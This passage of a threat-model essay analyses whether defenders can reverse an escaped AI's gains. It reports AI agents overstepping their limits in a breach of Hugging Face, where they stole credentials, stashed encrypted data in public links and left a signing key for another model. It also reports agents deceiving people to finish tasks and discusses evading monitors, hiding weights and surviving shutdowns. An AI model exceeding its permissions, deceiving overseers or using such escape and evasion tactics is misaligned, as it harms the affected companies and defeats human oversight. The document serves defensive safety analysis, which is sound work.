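Waiting for an escaped copy to become outdated therefore works only in a long conflict. A copy that hides for two years before acting will face much better models. If the conflict is over in three months, the copy will be close to the frontier throughout, so its escape will count as irreversible.

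### How much a stolen model is worth

An AI could also sell its weights. *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property* (Xu and Shulman, 2021) argues that an escaped AI would be much richer than it looks. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means an AI about as capable as people across most tasks.) In the paper's example, a company called Alpha spends a trillion dollars training an AI called Alice, which then copies itself onto the internet. Alpha has between 100 and a million times more resources than Alice, so Alice initially seems to have no chance of catching up.

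They compare Alice to an employee who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund with $100 million, only 0.01% of the fund's money. But if the employee also knows the fund's secret trading strategies, the employee may be taking closer to 10% of its value. Similarly, Alice has its own weights, which are most of what makes Alpha valuable.

Xu and Shulman then estimate what a competitor, Beta, might pay. They assume that a monopoly on Alice would be worth one to three times the cost of training, that competition between Alpha and Beta would halve the profits, and that Beta would get 10% to 50% of the market. They conclude that the weights are worth between $50 billion and $1.5 trillion to Beta. The lower figure follows from the assumptions:

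$1 trillion × ½ × 10% = $50 billion

The upper one doesn't:

$3 trillion × ½ × 50% = $750 billion

The top of the range does not seem to include the halving. This doesn't weaken the argument much, since $750 billion would still be an enormous sum for an escaped model.

Ben Pace argued in a comment on the post that a second seller may destroy far more than half the profit, because two competitors can keep undercutting each other until the price falls to the cost of production. Xu replied that he was unsure how this works out in practice, and that producing one more unit of software costs very little.

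The market of 2026 partly supports both sides. Being a few months ahead is clearly worth a lot. Tom's Hardware reports that closed models took 96% of the revenue on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, between May and September 2025, although open-weight models were only months behind. But the value of a lead doesn't last. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports that the price of performance comparable to GPT-4 fell from about $20 to $0.40 per million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) in three years, halving roughly every six months. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, describe the fear that open-weight models will drive down the leading developers' profits in the same way.

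A buyer of stolen weights would therefore be paying for a head start. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, so a Chinese buyer might save about that much time. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annual revenue at more than $65 billion, or about $38 billion over seven months. That is only a rough guide, because a buyer would have running costs and would share the market, but it is well below a trillion dollars.

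The price is even lower because copies of the weights can't be recalled. Alice keeps its weights after selling them and can sell them again, and Beta can't check that it is the only customer. Beta would also be running a model that has its own reasons for wanting the deal. Perhaps the money would matter less to Alice than what else the buyer could provide. A company with its own data centre, in a country that won't cooperate with Alpha's, could give Alice both compute and protection.

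Several commenters thought that comparing the two sides' wealth was the wrong approach. Donald Hobson argued that Alice wouldn't need to outgrow Alpha if it could sabotage the company, steal from it or trick its staff. Daniel Kokotajlo agreed, and compared Alice to the Spanish and Portuguese conquerors who defeated much larger forces. He added that the copy of Alice still inside Alpha might refuse to work or quietly undermine its plans, and that the law binds Alpha but not the escaped copy, although Alpha might be able to call on the government for military strikes. Alice could even win by causing a catastrophe that left both sides with little.

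I think the commenters are right that wealth alone won't decide such a conflict. Xu and Shulman's argument is still a useful warning against assuming that an escaped copy would have no money, particularly in its first few months.

### Could a copy keep itself up to date?

A model that could improve itself might never become obsolete. The most direct way would be to train a successor, which takes a great deal of compute. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations to train Kimi K2.5, which came out in January 2026. Suppose that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations per second, a reasonable figure for the H100 chips in some of Palisade's tests. The time needed on 64 chips is then:

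5.8 × 10²⁴ ÷ (64 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 2.3 × 10⁸ seconds, or about seven years

To finish within four months, the AI would need about 1,400 chips. Epoch AI's more speculative estimate for GPT-5 is eleven times higher, which would mean about 16,000 chips. Both models are already well behind the frontier, so a successor that could compete today would probably need more.

Distillation, which Air and colleagues mention, would be cheaper. It would let an old copy learn from a newer model by asking it questions. The 16 million exchanges with Claude show that people can do this on a large scale before a developer stops them. The AI could also improve the software around the model, which would be cheaper too and would not require changing the weights. Air and colleagues expect that better software would raise success rates in their own experiment.

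An escaped AI could also abandon its old weights and run the newest open-weight model instead. It would then never be further behind the frontier than the best downloadable model, which currently trails by three to ten months. But the new model wouldn't share its aims. The AI would have to train those aims into the model and then judge whether the training had worked, which is the same problem its own developers failed to solve. It might find this easier than they did, since people can already remove an open-weight model's safety training with a modest amount of further training. Still, each upgrade would carry a real risk that the new model ended up with different aims.

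None of these methods would obviously put the copy ahead of its developers. The developers can also use distillation and better software, and they have the original model, newer models and far more chips. To overtake them, the copy would need a discovery they had missed or enough stolen compute to make up the difference.

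## Can leaked secrets be made worthless after the fact?

As with copied weights, defenders can rarely take back a copied secret, so their main remedy is to reduce its value. Whether that can work depends on what the secret is about.

A company can make a leaked password useless within a minute by changing it. A software maker can repair a flaw that attackers have learned about, though everyone who runs the software then has to install the repair. Leaked fingerprints and weapon designs have no such remedy, because nobody can give a person new fingerprints or stop a working design from working.

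A single leak often includes all of these. If someone copies a company's source code, the staff can change any passwords in it and fix any flaws they find, but the thief will still know how the product works. The thief can also keep searching the code for flaws the staff missed, on a computer the company can't see.

### Passwords and keys

Programs log in to other programs using credentials such as keys and tokens, which are long strings of characters that work like passwords. Programmers often write credentials into code by mistake and then publish the code. Cankurt (2026), in *Secrets Sprawl Statistics 2026*, cites a count of 28.65 million new credentials in public code on GitHub in 2025, 34% more than the year before.

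Leaked credentials are easy to cancel, but most owners don't cancel them. According to GitGuardian's *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, more than 64% of the leaked credentials it had confirmed as working in 2022 still worked in January 2026, down from nearly 70% a year earlier. Owners therefore cancelled only about one in twelve of the remaining working credentials during 2025. At that pace, half of those that worked in January 2026 will still work about eight years later.

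Among more recent leaks, GitGuardian found that 66% of credentials from 2023, 70% from 2024 and 77% from 2025 still worked. Owners who cancel a leaked credential seem to mostly do so soon after the leak, while the others seem to rarely cancel it at all. GitGuardian sells tools for finding leaked credentials, so it has an interest in alarming figures, and it acknowledges that many working credentials don't give access to anything important. Still, testing whether an old key works is simple and leaves little room for exaggeration.

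Organizations usually leave a leaked key in place because they fear an outage. Staff may not know every program that uses the key, and any program they miss will stop working when they change it. In a conflict, defenders would have to accept some of these outages, and an AI could force more of them by stealing each new key.

### Software flaws

The US National Security Agency developed EternalBlue, an attack tool that used a flaw in how Windows computers share files. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, and a month later a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool. On 12 May somebody released WannaCry, a program that used EternalBlue to spread between computers, locking the files on each and demanding payment. Within days it had reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Britain's National Audit Office later found that it had affected at least 81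 of the 236 health service trusts in England.

Microsoft had released a patch before the leak, but millions of computer owners still had to install it. They had 59 days to do so before WannaCry. On 27 June, 105 days after the patch, enough computers were still unpatched for another malicious program, NotPetya, to cause damage that the US government put at about $10 billion, although NotPetya also had other ways of spreading.

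Verizon reports a median of 43 days to fully patch a flaw, which suggests that a similar attack would still find many targets today. Attackers can also learn about a flaw from its patch. GLM-5.3, for example, built working attacks from Firefox's fixes. Once a patch is released, owners therefore need to install it before attackers work out how to exploit the flaw.

### Facts that stay true

In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management announced that intruders had copied security-clearance background checks covering 21.5 million people. The records listed relatives, foreign contacts, debts and past drug use, and included the fingerprints of 5.6 million people.

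The government paid for identity-theft monitoring, which Congress extended until 2026. Monitoring helps if a thief opens a bank account in somebody's name, but it doesn't stop a foreign intelligence service from recognising American officers. If an agency stops accepting fingerprints as a way to log in, the stolen prints become useless for that purpose. But they could still identify an officer who crosses a border under a false name in 2040, because the officer's fingerprints will be the same as in 2015.

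Defenders can sometimes make a leaked secret less valuable by changing whatever depends on it. The CIA reportedly withdrew several officers from the US embassy in Beijing as a precaution after the breach. That made the stolen records less useful for finding those officers, but the CIA lost the work they would have done there.

Defenders can usually control the material needed to use a dangerous design. In 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed it. The United States couldn't change the leaked design, but the Soviet Union still had to produce plutonium, which took years and a large industry. Defenders wouldn't have that delay if a stolen design needed only common materials.

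Research methods fall in between. A developer can't make a good training method stop working, but the method loses much of its value once competitors have discovered it too, as with copied weights. A misaligned AI might not need to steal these methods, because an AI that does much of a developer's research already knows them.

### Encrypted files that become readable later

A thief can also copy encrypted files, which are scrambled so that only someone with the right key can read them. If the thief later gets the key or finds a way to break the encryption, the stolen copy becomes readable. The owner can re-encrypt its own copy with a stronger method, but not the thief's.

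RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on the difficulty of splitting very large numbers into their prime factors. Ordinary computers might need billions of years to solve problems of this sort, while a powerful enough quantum computer might need minutes, according to Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers*. A quantum computer's size is usually measured by its number of physical qubits, the quantum counterpart of ordinary bits.

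Estimates of how large a quantum computer must be to break common encryption have fallen steeply. Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* reports that in 2012 researchers thought breaking a common form of RSA, with 2048-bit keys, would take a billion physical qubits. By 2019 the estimate was 20 million. According to Physics World, it had dropped to 100,000 by February 2026, and the company Oratomic has since reduced it to 10,000. The estimates assume different kinds of machine, so they aren't strictly comparable, but they fell 100,000-fold in about fourteen years. Most of that fall came from better methods rather than better machines. An owner who judged in 2012 that stolen files would stay unreadable for decades could therefore have been badly wrong even if no one had built a new computer.

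Suppose an agency must keep each personnel file secret for 15 years, it needs five years to switch to stronger encryption, and a machine that can break the old encryption arrives in 12 years. The switch protects only what the agency encrypts afterwards. A thief who copies a new file today will be able to read it for the last three of its 15 years, and a thief who copies a new file just before the switch will be able to read it for the last eight.

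AI may shorten the wait. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that researchers used the company's model Claude Mythos Preview to find better attacks on two systems. These are HAWK, a message-signing method designed to withstand quantum computers, and a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher in which both sides share one key. Neither attack affects any system in use.

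A digital signature proves who sent a message, so if HAWK failed, defenders could make forgeries useless by no longer accepting HAWK signatures. But if the full version of AES failed, a thief could read encrypted files copied years earlier, even if the defenders had since switched to another cipher. In a short conflict, this would matter only if the AI broke the encryption before the conflict was decided, and the AI would have good reason to keep such a discovery secret.

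### What OpenAI's models took

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. Nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's later technical report, an unreleased research model carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Both models ran as many separate agents that left messages for one another.

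The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one machine. They downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, databases, internal messaging and private network. They also posted some of the company's private data on public websites.

Hugging Face's customers seem to have lost little. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's finding that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, apparently connected with the tests.

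On 19 July, agents also read 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's own systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out that these included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An AI that wanted to stay hidden might have used them to interfere with the monitoring, depending on what they allowed, and that could have been a disabling loss.

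The table sets out what the two companies, and the maker of the software the agents escaped through, did about each loss.

| Loss | Remedy | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Control of Hugging Face's servers | Hugging Face closed the flaws and rebuilt the affected machines | Done by 16 July, five days after the agents first ran a command there |
| Hugging Face's credentials | Hugging Face cancelled and replaced them | By 16 July for the known ones; by the end of July for all the keys later found in public |
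| Four private code repositories | None for the copies | – |
| Private data on public websites | Hugging Face cancelled the keys it contained | Some copies were still public in late September |
| Administrator access to OpenAI's package server | OpenAI removed 22 accounts and disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages | In the first hours of 20 July, less than a day after the alert |
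| 956 secrets at OpenAI | OpenAI started cancelling affected credentials | Started on 19 July; no completion date in OpenAI's report |
| An unknown flaw in the package server's software | The maker, JFrog, released a fix | By 28 July, about three weeks after the agents first used it |

Most of the dates for Hugging Face come from its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) is the source for when OpenAI's cancellations started, and The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026) is the source for the fix.

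This response was fast by industry standards. Within days, the companies began changing everything they could, whereas most of the leaked credentials in GitGuardian's sample have kept working for years.

The widely repeated claim that Hugging Face rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure from clean copies is second-hand. Rob T. Lee reported it for the security training organisation SANS, explaining that the agents had scattered test code across the servers and staff couldn't tell it from real malicious programs. Lee was in a good position to know, because he co-wrote a review of the incident that Hugging Face's own team checked. But in its disclosure, Hugging Face says only that it rebuilt the compromised machines, not what share they made up. Lee also writes that, according to Hugging Face, the agents took no user data, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account that they downloaded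 a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account. The figure of a third is still plausible, since staff who can't tell which machines are clean have to rebuild the doubtful ones too.

### The copies stayed public

The agents stored material and passed it to one another on public websites, where other people could find it. In SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a security team describes finding two public Hugging Face repositories that the agents had filled in less than nine hours. The team listed 544 items and retrieved 510. Hugging Face had also sent every file to VirusTotal to be scanned for malicious code, and VirusTotal's subscribers can still obtain them. Even if Hugging Face deletes the originals, other people will still have copies.

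A larger store came to light two months later. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* found that the agents had created almost a million links on a public link-shortening site and hidden fragments of code and data in them. The investigators reassembled more than 80,000 pieces. The links had been public the whole time. Hugging Face knew that the agents had used such sites but hadn't known about these links, though it said that the contents duplicated material it already had.

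Hugging Face told the investigators that it had cancelled all the access keys in July, so any key found in September was useless. But it asked them to remove the details of its internal infrastructure before publishing, because those could still be sensitive. Hugging Face could not change the layout of its whole network in a few days, as it could with the keys.

The agents had also encrypted some fragments and left the keys in other chains of links. The investigators withheld whatever they hadn't decoded. An AI can therefore post stolen data publicly and still leave defenders unsure what it took.

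OpenAI had more control over the copies on its own machines. The agents had brought the 731-megabyte file back into OpenAI's test environment, where the company could delete it. OpenAI reported that by 23 July it had shut down all work with the research models and locked up their weights, although six days later it found and shut down one more version. If OpenAI had held every copy of the stolen data, deleting the copies and shutting down the agents that had read them would have come close to returning the data. This remedy is available only while the AI runs on machines its developer controls, and here the agents had already put copies elsewhere.

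The agents were looking for test answers and didn't seem to need most of what they took. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, quotes a Hugging Face engineer who noticed that the agents ran every destructive cloud command only as a simulation. An AI preparing for a conflict could have taken the same code and used it months later, so the small amount of harm in this case is weak evidence of how much the copies would be worth to such an AI.

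### A key left behind for another model

OpenAI had already repaired its systems once before the break-in. On 5 July, after an outage, its staff discovered that agents had gained administrator access to an internal server that supplies software packages. They took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt server running about five and a half hours after opening the incident. The repair worked against the flaw they knew about, and three early attempts by agents to reach outside addresses through the new server failed. But OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July, and just after midnight on 8 July, when the rebuilt server had been running for less than 47 hours, agents reached the internet again. The report attributes this to a separate, previously unknown flaw.

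On 13 July, agents stole the server's signing key. A server of this kind issues digital passes to its users and signs each one with the key to show that it is genuine. Anyone with the key can forge passes, including passes for administrators. Cancelling a forged pass or deleting an account therefore stops the thief only briefly, because the thief can make another.

OpenAI didn't know about the theft, so it didn't change the key. Six days later, agents running on a different unreleased model found the key material in a part of the server that anyone with access could read. The earlier agents had left it there, along with the code needed to use it. The new agents made themselves an administrator pass, and the server accepted it.

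So a secret can remain dangerous after the AI that stole it has stopped working. The second model only had to find the stolen material, without repeating the theft or getting any help from the first. Shutting down the AI that stole a secret is therefore less effective than it sounds, since another AI with similar aims or a human criminal may find the same material.

On 20 July, OpenAI removed the 22 administrator accounts, one of which had existed for about eight hours. More importantly, it blocked its research environment's access to the package server and then removed the server from that environment. An owner can thus devalue a key by removing the service it opens, as well as by replacing the key. This works only for a service the owner can do without, and a hospital can't do without its patient records.

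### Finding and changing everything in time

To make a leak worthless, defenders first have to know what leaked. Hugging Face recovered records of more than 17,000 actions by the agents and used AI to work out which credentials they had touched. The company estimates that this took hours instead of days, but it depended on having the records. Another organization may also hold the missing information. OpenAI found Hugging Face's credentials among the agents' files on 20 July, asked the company about them, and learned that it had already replaced two of them. Until then, neither company had known that they were investigating the same attack.

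Defenders who don't know what leaked can replace every credential that might have. Hugging Face began a wider replacement of credentials as a precaution, and Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists mass replacement among the measures that worked. This takes more work and risks more outages, but it doesn't require completely reconstructing what the AI did. However, it can only cover credentials that somebody remembers exist. If OpenAI's staff had changed 99% of the 956 secrets, nine or ten would still work, and one of them might be enough for an AI to get back in and read the replacements.

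They also have to be quick. Agents first obtained production credentials from Hugging Face at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, and by 05:04 they had posted them where other agents could use them. Nobody could reasonably expect staff to notice the theft and replace the credentials in those 26 minutes.

Hugging Face had more time to respond to the theft of another key. Agents took a key to its private network at 20:18 the same day and connected with it at 22:59 the following evening. Less than two hours later, they used the connection to download the company's source code. Hugging Face had more than 26 hours to close that route by changing one key. But 11 July was a Saturday, and the company later promised to improve its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that they hadn't been doing so.

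Changing a leaked key can't protect code that has already been downloaded with it. Each use of a secret can produce new gains that have to be remedied separately, and some of them can't be remedied. A leaked password that takes a week to change may therefore be a reversible loss in itself but still lead to an irreversible one.

Credentials that expire automatically avoid some of this, because they become worthless whether or not anyone notices the theft. They work like the scheduled resets in FlipIt. The files the security team found on Hugging Face included a cloud credential that lasted a little over six hours. The agents posted it two to three hours after it was issued, so anyone who picked it up had at most about four hours to use it. The same files contained a database credential with no expiry date, which would work until somebody changed it.

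Shorter credential lifetimes help more against slow thieves than fast ones. OpenAI calculated that its agents went from running code on one of Hugging Face's servers to administrator access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. A credential that expires after a day would still have been valid then. One that expires after ten minutes would give an AI much less time to use it, but the AI could keep renewing it for as long as it controlled the system that issues credentials.

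## Can defenders take back computing power the AI has acquired?

Defenders can realistically take back computing power from an AI, and more completely than they can take back a copied file. A chip can do only so many calculations each second, so any capacity the AI uses is unavailable to the chip's owner. If the owner regains control, the AI loses that capacity and the owner can use it again.

The chips also sit in a building, where somebody can unplug them no matter what software they are running, and they use electricity. An H100 chip needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. An AI might need 1,400 of them to train a successor in four months. Those would draw about two megawatts, as much as 1,600 American homes, and somebody would have to arrange that supply with a power company. But eight chips, enough to run a mid-sized model, draw about 11 kilowatts,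 roughly what an electric car uses while charging at home.

The hard step is therefore finding the machines. An AI could get them in four ways, each with its own remedy. The times in the table are rough guesses, counted from when defenders know where the AI is running.

| Route | Remedy | What defenders must find out first | Time after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised use inside a developer | Stop the jobs | Which running jobs nobody approved | Minutes |
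| Rented cloud capacity | Close the account | Which paying customer is the AI | Minutes to hours |
| Hijacked machines | Clean or disconnect them | Which machines it has hijacked, often without the owners noticing | Days to months |
| Bought or hidden hardware | Seize it | Where it is and who controls it | Days, or much longer abroad |

### Unauthorised jobs inside a developer

A developer owns its machines and can stop any job without asking anyone. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined how well this would work in practice. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is about "rogue deployments", groups of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and told METR how they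 used and monitored them.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) assesses whether AI agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment. The tests included six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. The agents could finish some software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but they were much weaker at stealth, strategy and predicting an opponent. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions in order to finish, or to look as if they had. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

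METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but not a highly robust one. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company had made shutting it down a high priority. Both limits apply only if the company has already noticed something.

Companies increasingly rely on AI models to monitor other AI models. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a test in which Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. It caught eight of the attacks every time and missed 20 every time. A METR researcher also spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a misaligned model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. However, the monitors weren't reading the researcher's notes. METR thinks monitors that read the notes would have caught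 the researcher almost immediately, and that current models would find it very hard to fool them because these models have to reason in writing to do difficult tasks.

The companies had some influence over what METR published, since they could redact what they had shared or silently leave the project before approving the release of their information. METR also admits leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It stands by its conclusions, but it expected rogue deployments to become much more robust within months and tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026.

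OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face four months after METR's assessment period. OpenAI has since changed its procedure so that an AI monitor alerts staff, who must pause the suspicious activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. According to Axios, OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The rule is sensible because staff must pause the agents if they can't decide whether an alarm is false, and pausing a harmless job for an hour usually does little harm. Half an hour can still be too long, since the agents needed only 26 minutes to steal Hugging Face's production credentials and post them for one another.

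### Rented machines

A cloud company can close an account within minutes and rent the same machines to someone else the same day. There are also tools for cutting off an agent, such as the "Agent Kill Switch" sold by MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce. It can stop a single request, one agent or a company's whole account, and then blocks the credentials the agent would need to continue.

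All this helps only if defenders know which agent or account to stop. An AI that pays its bills looks like any other customer. It could open accounts with several companies in several countries, perhaps through people it has hired, so that losing one account would do it little harm. Each closure would also give the AI a hint about what had exposed that account. Defenders might do better to identify as many accounts as possible and close them all at once, though the AI would keep working while they looked. The same strategy applies in the version of FlipThem where the attacker needs only one server.

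### Hijacked machines

Criminals have hijacked computers for decades, so defenders have a long record of trying to take them back. The criminals usually organise the machines into a botnet, a network of infected computers that one operator controls while their owners keep using them.

Emotet was a botnet that spread through emails, and its operators hired it out to other criminals. On 27 January 2021, Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) announced that authorities from eight countries had taken control of its infrastructure. This cut off the operators but left Emotet on the victims' machines. According to International Business Times' *Dangerous Malware Disrupted From Operation Months After Uninstalling Delay*, the police used the captured network to send out a program that uninstalled it on 25 April, 88 days after the announcement.

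Emotet's operators rebuilt it that November by installing a new version on computers that another botnet, TrickBot, had already infected. The police had returned control of the original machines to their owners, but the operators still knew how to build a botnet.

The stock model from earlier shows why a takedown can have such a short effect: the defenders' head start fades, just as the AI's does. Suppose an AI seizes 10% of the defenders' servers each day and they recover 1% of the AI's, so that its share settles at 91%. If the defenders then free every server at once but neither rate changes, the AI is halfway back to its old share in just over six days. For a lasting improvement, the defenders have to make new break-ins harder or routine recovery faster.

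Recent takedowns have been much larger, but other attackers can still take over the freed devices unless somebody repairs the flaw that made them vulnerable. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) describes an operation on 19 March against four botnets that had together hijacked more than three million devices, mostly things like webcams, video recorders and wifi routers. Investigators seized internet domains and virtual servers to cut the operators off from the devices. One of the four, KimWolf, had spread quickly through a flaw that a security firm made public on 2 January. The disclosure slowed KimWolf somewhat, but Krebs on Security (2026) reports that other botnets then copied its method and competed for the same vulnerable devices.

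The number of devices in a botnet is a poor guide to how hard it is to break up. In May 2026, the Dutch authorities acted against 200 servers that supported a botnet of 17 million devices, and the company hosting the servers took them offline, according to TechRadar's *17 million strong botnet of compromised devices dismantled by Dutch authorities*. The defenders could target the servers instead of the millions of devices.

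The Sality botnet had no central servers. Its infected machines passed commands to one another, which let it resist system-wide disruption for an exceptionally long time, according to Kapko's *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* (2026). On 31 August 2026 the security company CrowdStrike, working with the police, exploited the lists of other infected machines that Sality relied on, causing the network to cut off its own operator. CircleID puts Sality's peak at up to a million machines, and explains that the widely quoted figure of 11 million counts internet addresses over its whole lifetime. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) reports that the operator could reach just over 15,000 machines by the time of the takedown. Those machines still had to be cleaned, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* explains that a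 nonprofit, the Shadowserver Foundation, was working with internet providers to find them and notify their owners.

An AI that expected a takedown would presumably copy Sality's design rather than rely on 200 servers in one country. It might also avoid Sality's mistake, for example by having each machine accept only messages signed with a secret key.

Governments also run botnets. Uren (2026), in *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting*, notes that the United States has blocked several Chinese botnets in recent years, but expects China to keep running them because they are so useful. An AI that needed hijacked machines to survive would have an even stronger reason to rebuild its botnet.

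Botnets are an imperfect guide, because a hijacked webcam can't run a large model. An AI would need servers with powerful chips, whose owners are more likely to notice if their own work slows down. It could still use millions of cheap devices to disguise its traffic, attack other computers or store pieces of its weights.

### Bought and hidden hardware

If an AI buys chips through a front company, nobody reports them missing. Police have to find the building where the chips are kept, get a court's permission to enter it, and, if it is abroad, persuade another government to act. Tracking chips from the factory onwards, as governments track nuclear material, would make the search easier, but it would do little to help find chips that smugglers have already moved.

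A licence built into the chip would let defenders skip the search. Axios describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for chips that work only with valid authorisation. Defenders could refuse to renew the licence of a chip they had lost track of, and once it expired the chip would stop working wherever it was. This is devaluation, since the AI would still have the chip. If each licence lasted 30 days, a chip stolen at a random time would run for another 15 days on average. But the scheme wouldn't affect chips without the mechanism, and the countries with access to advanced chips would have to agree to build it into all of them. The think tank also says existing versions of the technology need strengthening against sophisticated attackers.

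### An AI spread across the world

If an AI had used all four routes in many countries, defenders might have to act before they knew which machines it controlled. Gruetzemacher divides the defenders' response into containment, neutralisation and recovery.

Containment means cutting the AI off from the data centres, networks, robots, factories and power it needs. In the mildest cases, defenders might isolate a single facility. In more serious cases, they would shut down whole cloud regions or parts of the internet, and in the worst, they would turn off the electricity supply, even though this could itself be a catastrophe. Neutralisation means removing the AI while these restrictions are still in place. Defenders should restore what they turned off only after the AI has been removed.

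If defenders end the shutdown too early, they are roughly back where they started. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI that has split its weights among many consumer devices and left behind a small program that follows the news and reassembles the model when the shutdown is ending. Gruetzemacher concedes that the AI might run very slowly this way, but it would have learned from its failed first attempt. It would only need to run until it found better machines.

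Defenders would therefore have to decide when to end a very costly shutdown without being able to check that the AI was gone. The only near-certain solutions Gruetzemacher offers are to leave some of the restrictions in place indefinitely or to replace the network and computing equipment altogether, which would mean building new machines instead of recovering the old ones.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, covers three options the United States might be able to use by itself, quickly and on a global scale.

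The most drastic is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. One explosion produces a pulse of more than 75% of the maximum strength over an area of only about 100,000 square kilometres. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take:

(150,000,000 × 0.1) ÷ 100,000 = 150 explosions

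Even then, the pulse might not disable its main target. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse tenfold, and large data centres may have similar protection. The pulse would be more likely to damage the power grid, which both the AI and the humans fighting it need. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear attack and respond with their own.

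Shutting down the internet would be less destructive, though still very harmful. Vermeer thinks the most manageable way might be to disable the root servers of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run these servers, nine of them headquartered in the United States. But other computers keep copies of the directory, so most lookups would still work for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the internet would mean disabling more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, as well as satellites and many private links. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but probably wouldn't stop an AI from finding other routes. Even after a complete shutdown, the AI would still be running on the machines it already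 had, and defenders would have to coordinate its removal without the internet.

The remaining option is to release other AI programs against the misaligned AI. Some would spread from machine to machine and use up computing power the AI would otherwise use, while others would find its copies and delete them. Nobody has shown that either would work, and Vermeer warns that humans could lose control of these programs too. Gruetzemacher thinks they would be more useful for neutralisation than for containment, because they can't immediately cut off an AI's power or network connections.

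Vermeer concludes that none of the existing tools is likely to be reliable. The paper deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, but Vermeer expects these to be better wherever defenders can identify specific targets. The extreme options are mostly for cases where defenders don't know where the AI is.

### How officials responded in an exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. The 50 players, 17 of them current or former US officials and the rest analysts, took the roles of the president's senior national security advisers.

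At the start of the game, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and utilities has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in game time, the players learn that AI agents carried it out. The agents have since spread around the world and begun taking over factories.

All four groups wanted to shut down the infected systems, but they didn't know which ones were most at risk or whether the government could organise a shutdown. The government would need help from the companies that made and used the systems, many of them abroad. The players also struggled to choose a response before they knew who was behind the attack. They wanted to prepare for a military conflict if China was responsible, but wanted China's help in locking down networks if it was an AI. They couldn't easily do both, so their uncertainty gave the AI more time.

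Some measures, such as isolating data centres the attacker might have compromised, made sense whoever the attacker was. Once the players knew they were facing an AI, every group wanted to attack it, but none was sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. One group pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the telephone and internet systems they would need to coordinate their response.

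Many players thought that an effective response might be nearly impossible by this stage. The scenario assumed that the AI had already spread worldwide, so their reaction is weak evidence of how likely such a spread is and better evidence of what the government lacked. The players asked for a list of systems to disconnect, a way to shut them down, secure communications, and backups for essential services. Somebody would have to prepare all of these before a crisis.

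### When recovery costs too much

Recovery can be extremely expensive if defenders don't know where an AI is, even if each machine is easy to clean. Suppose it is hiding on 1,000 of a country's million servers, and wiping and rebuilding a server costs $500 in labour and lost work. If the defenders know which 1,000 to rebuild, they spend $500,000. If they don't, they have to rebuild all one million, which costs $500 million. They would also have to do this almost simultaneously, or the AI could move from servers they hadn't reached to ones they had just cleaned.

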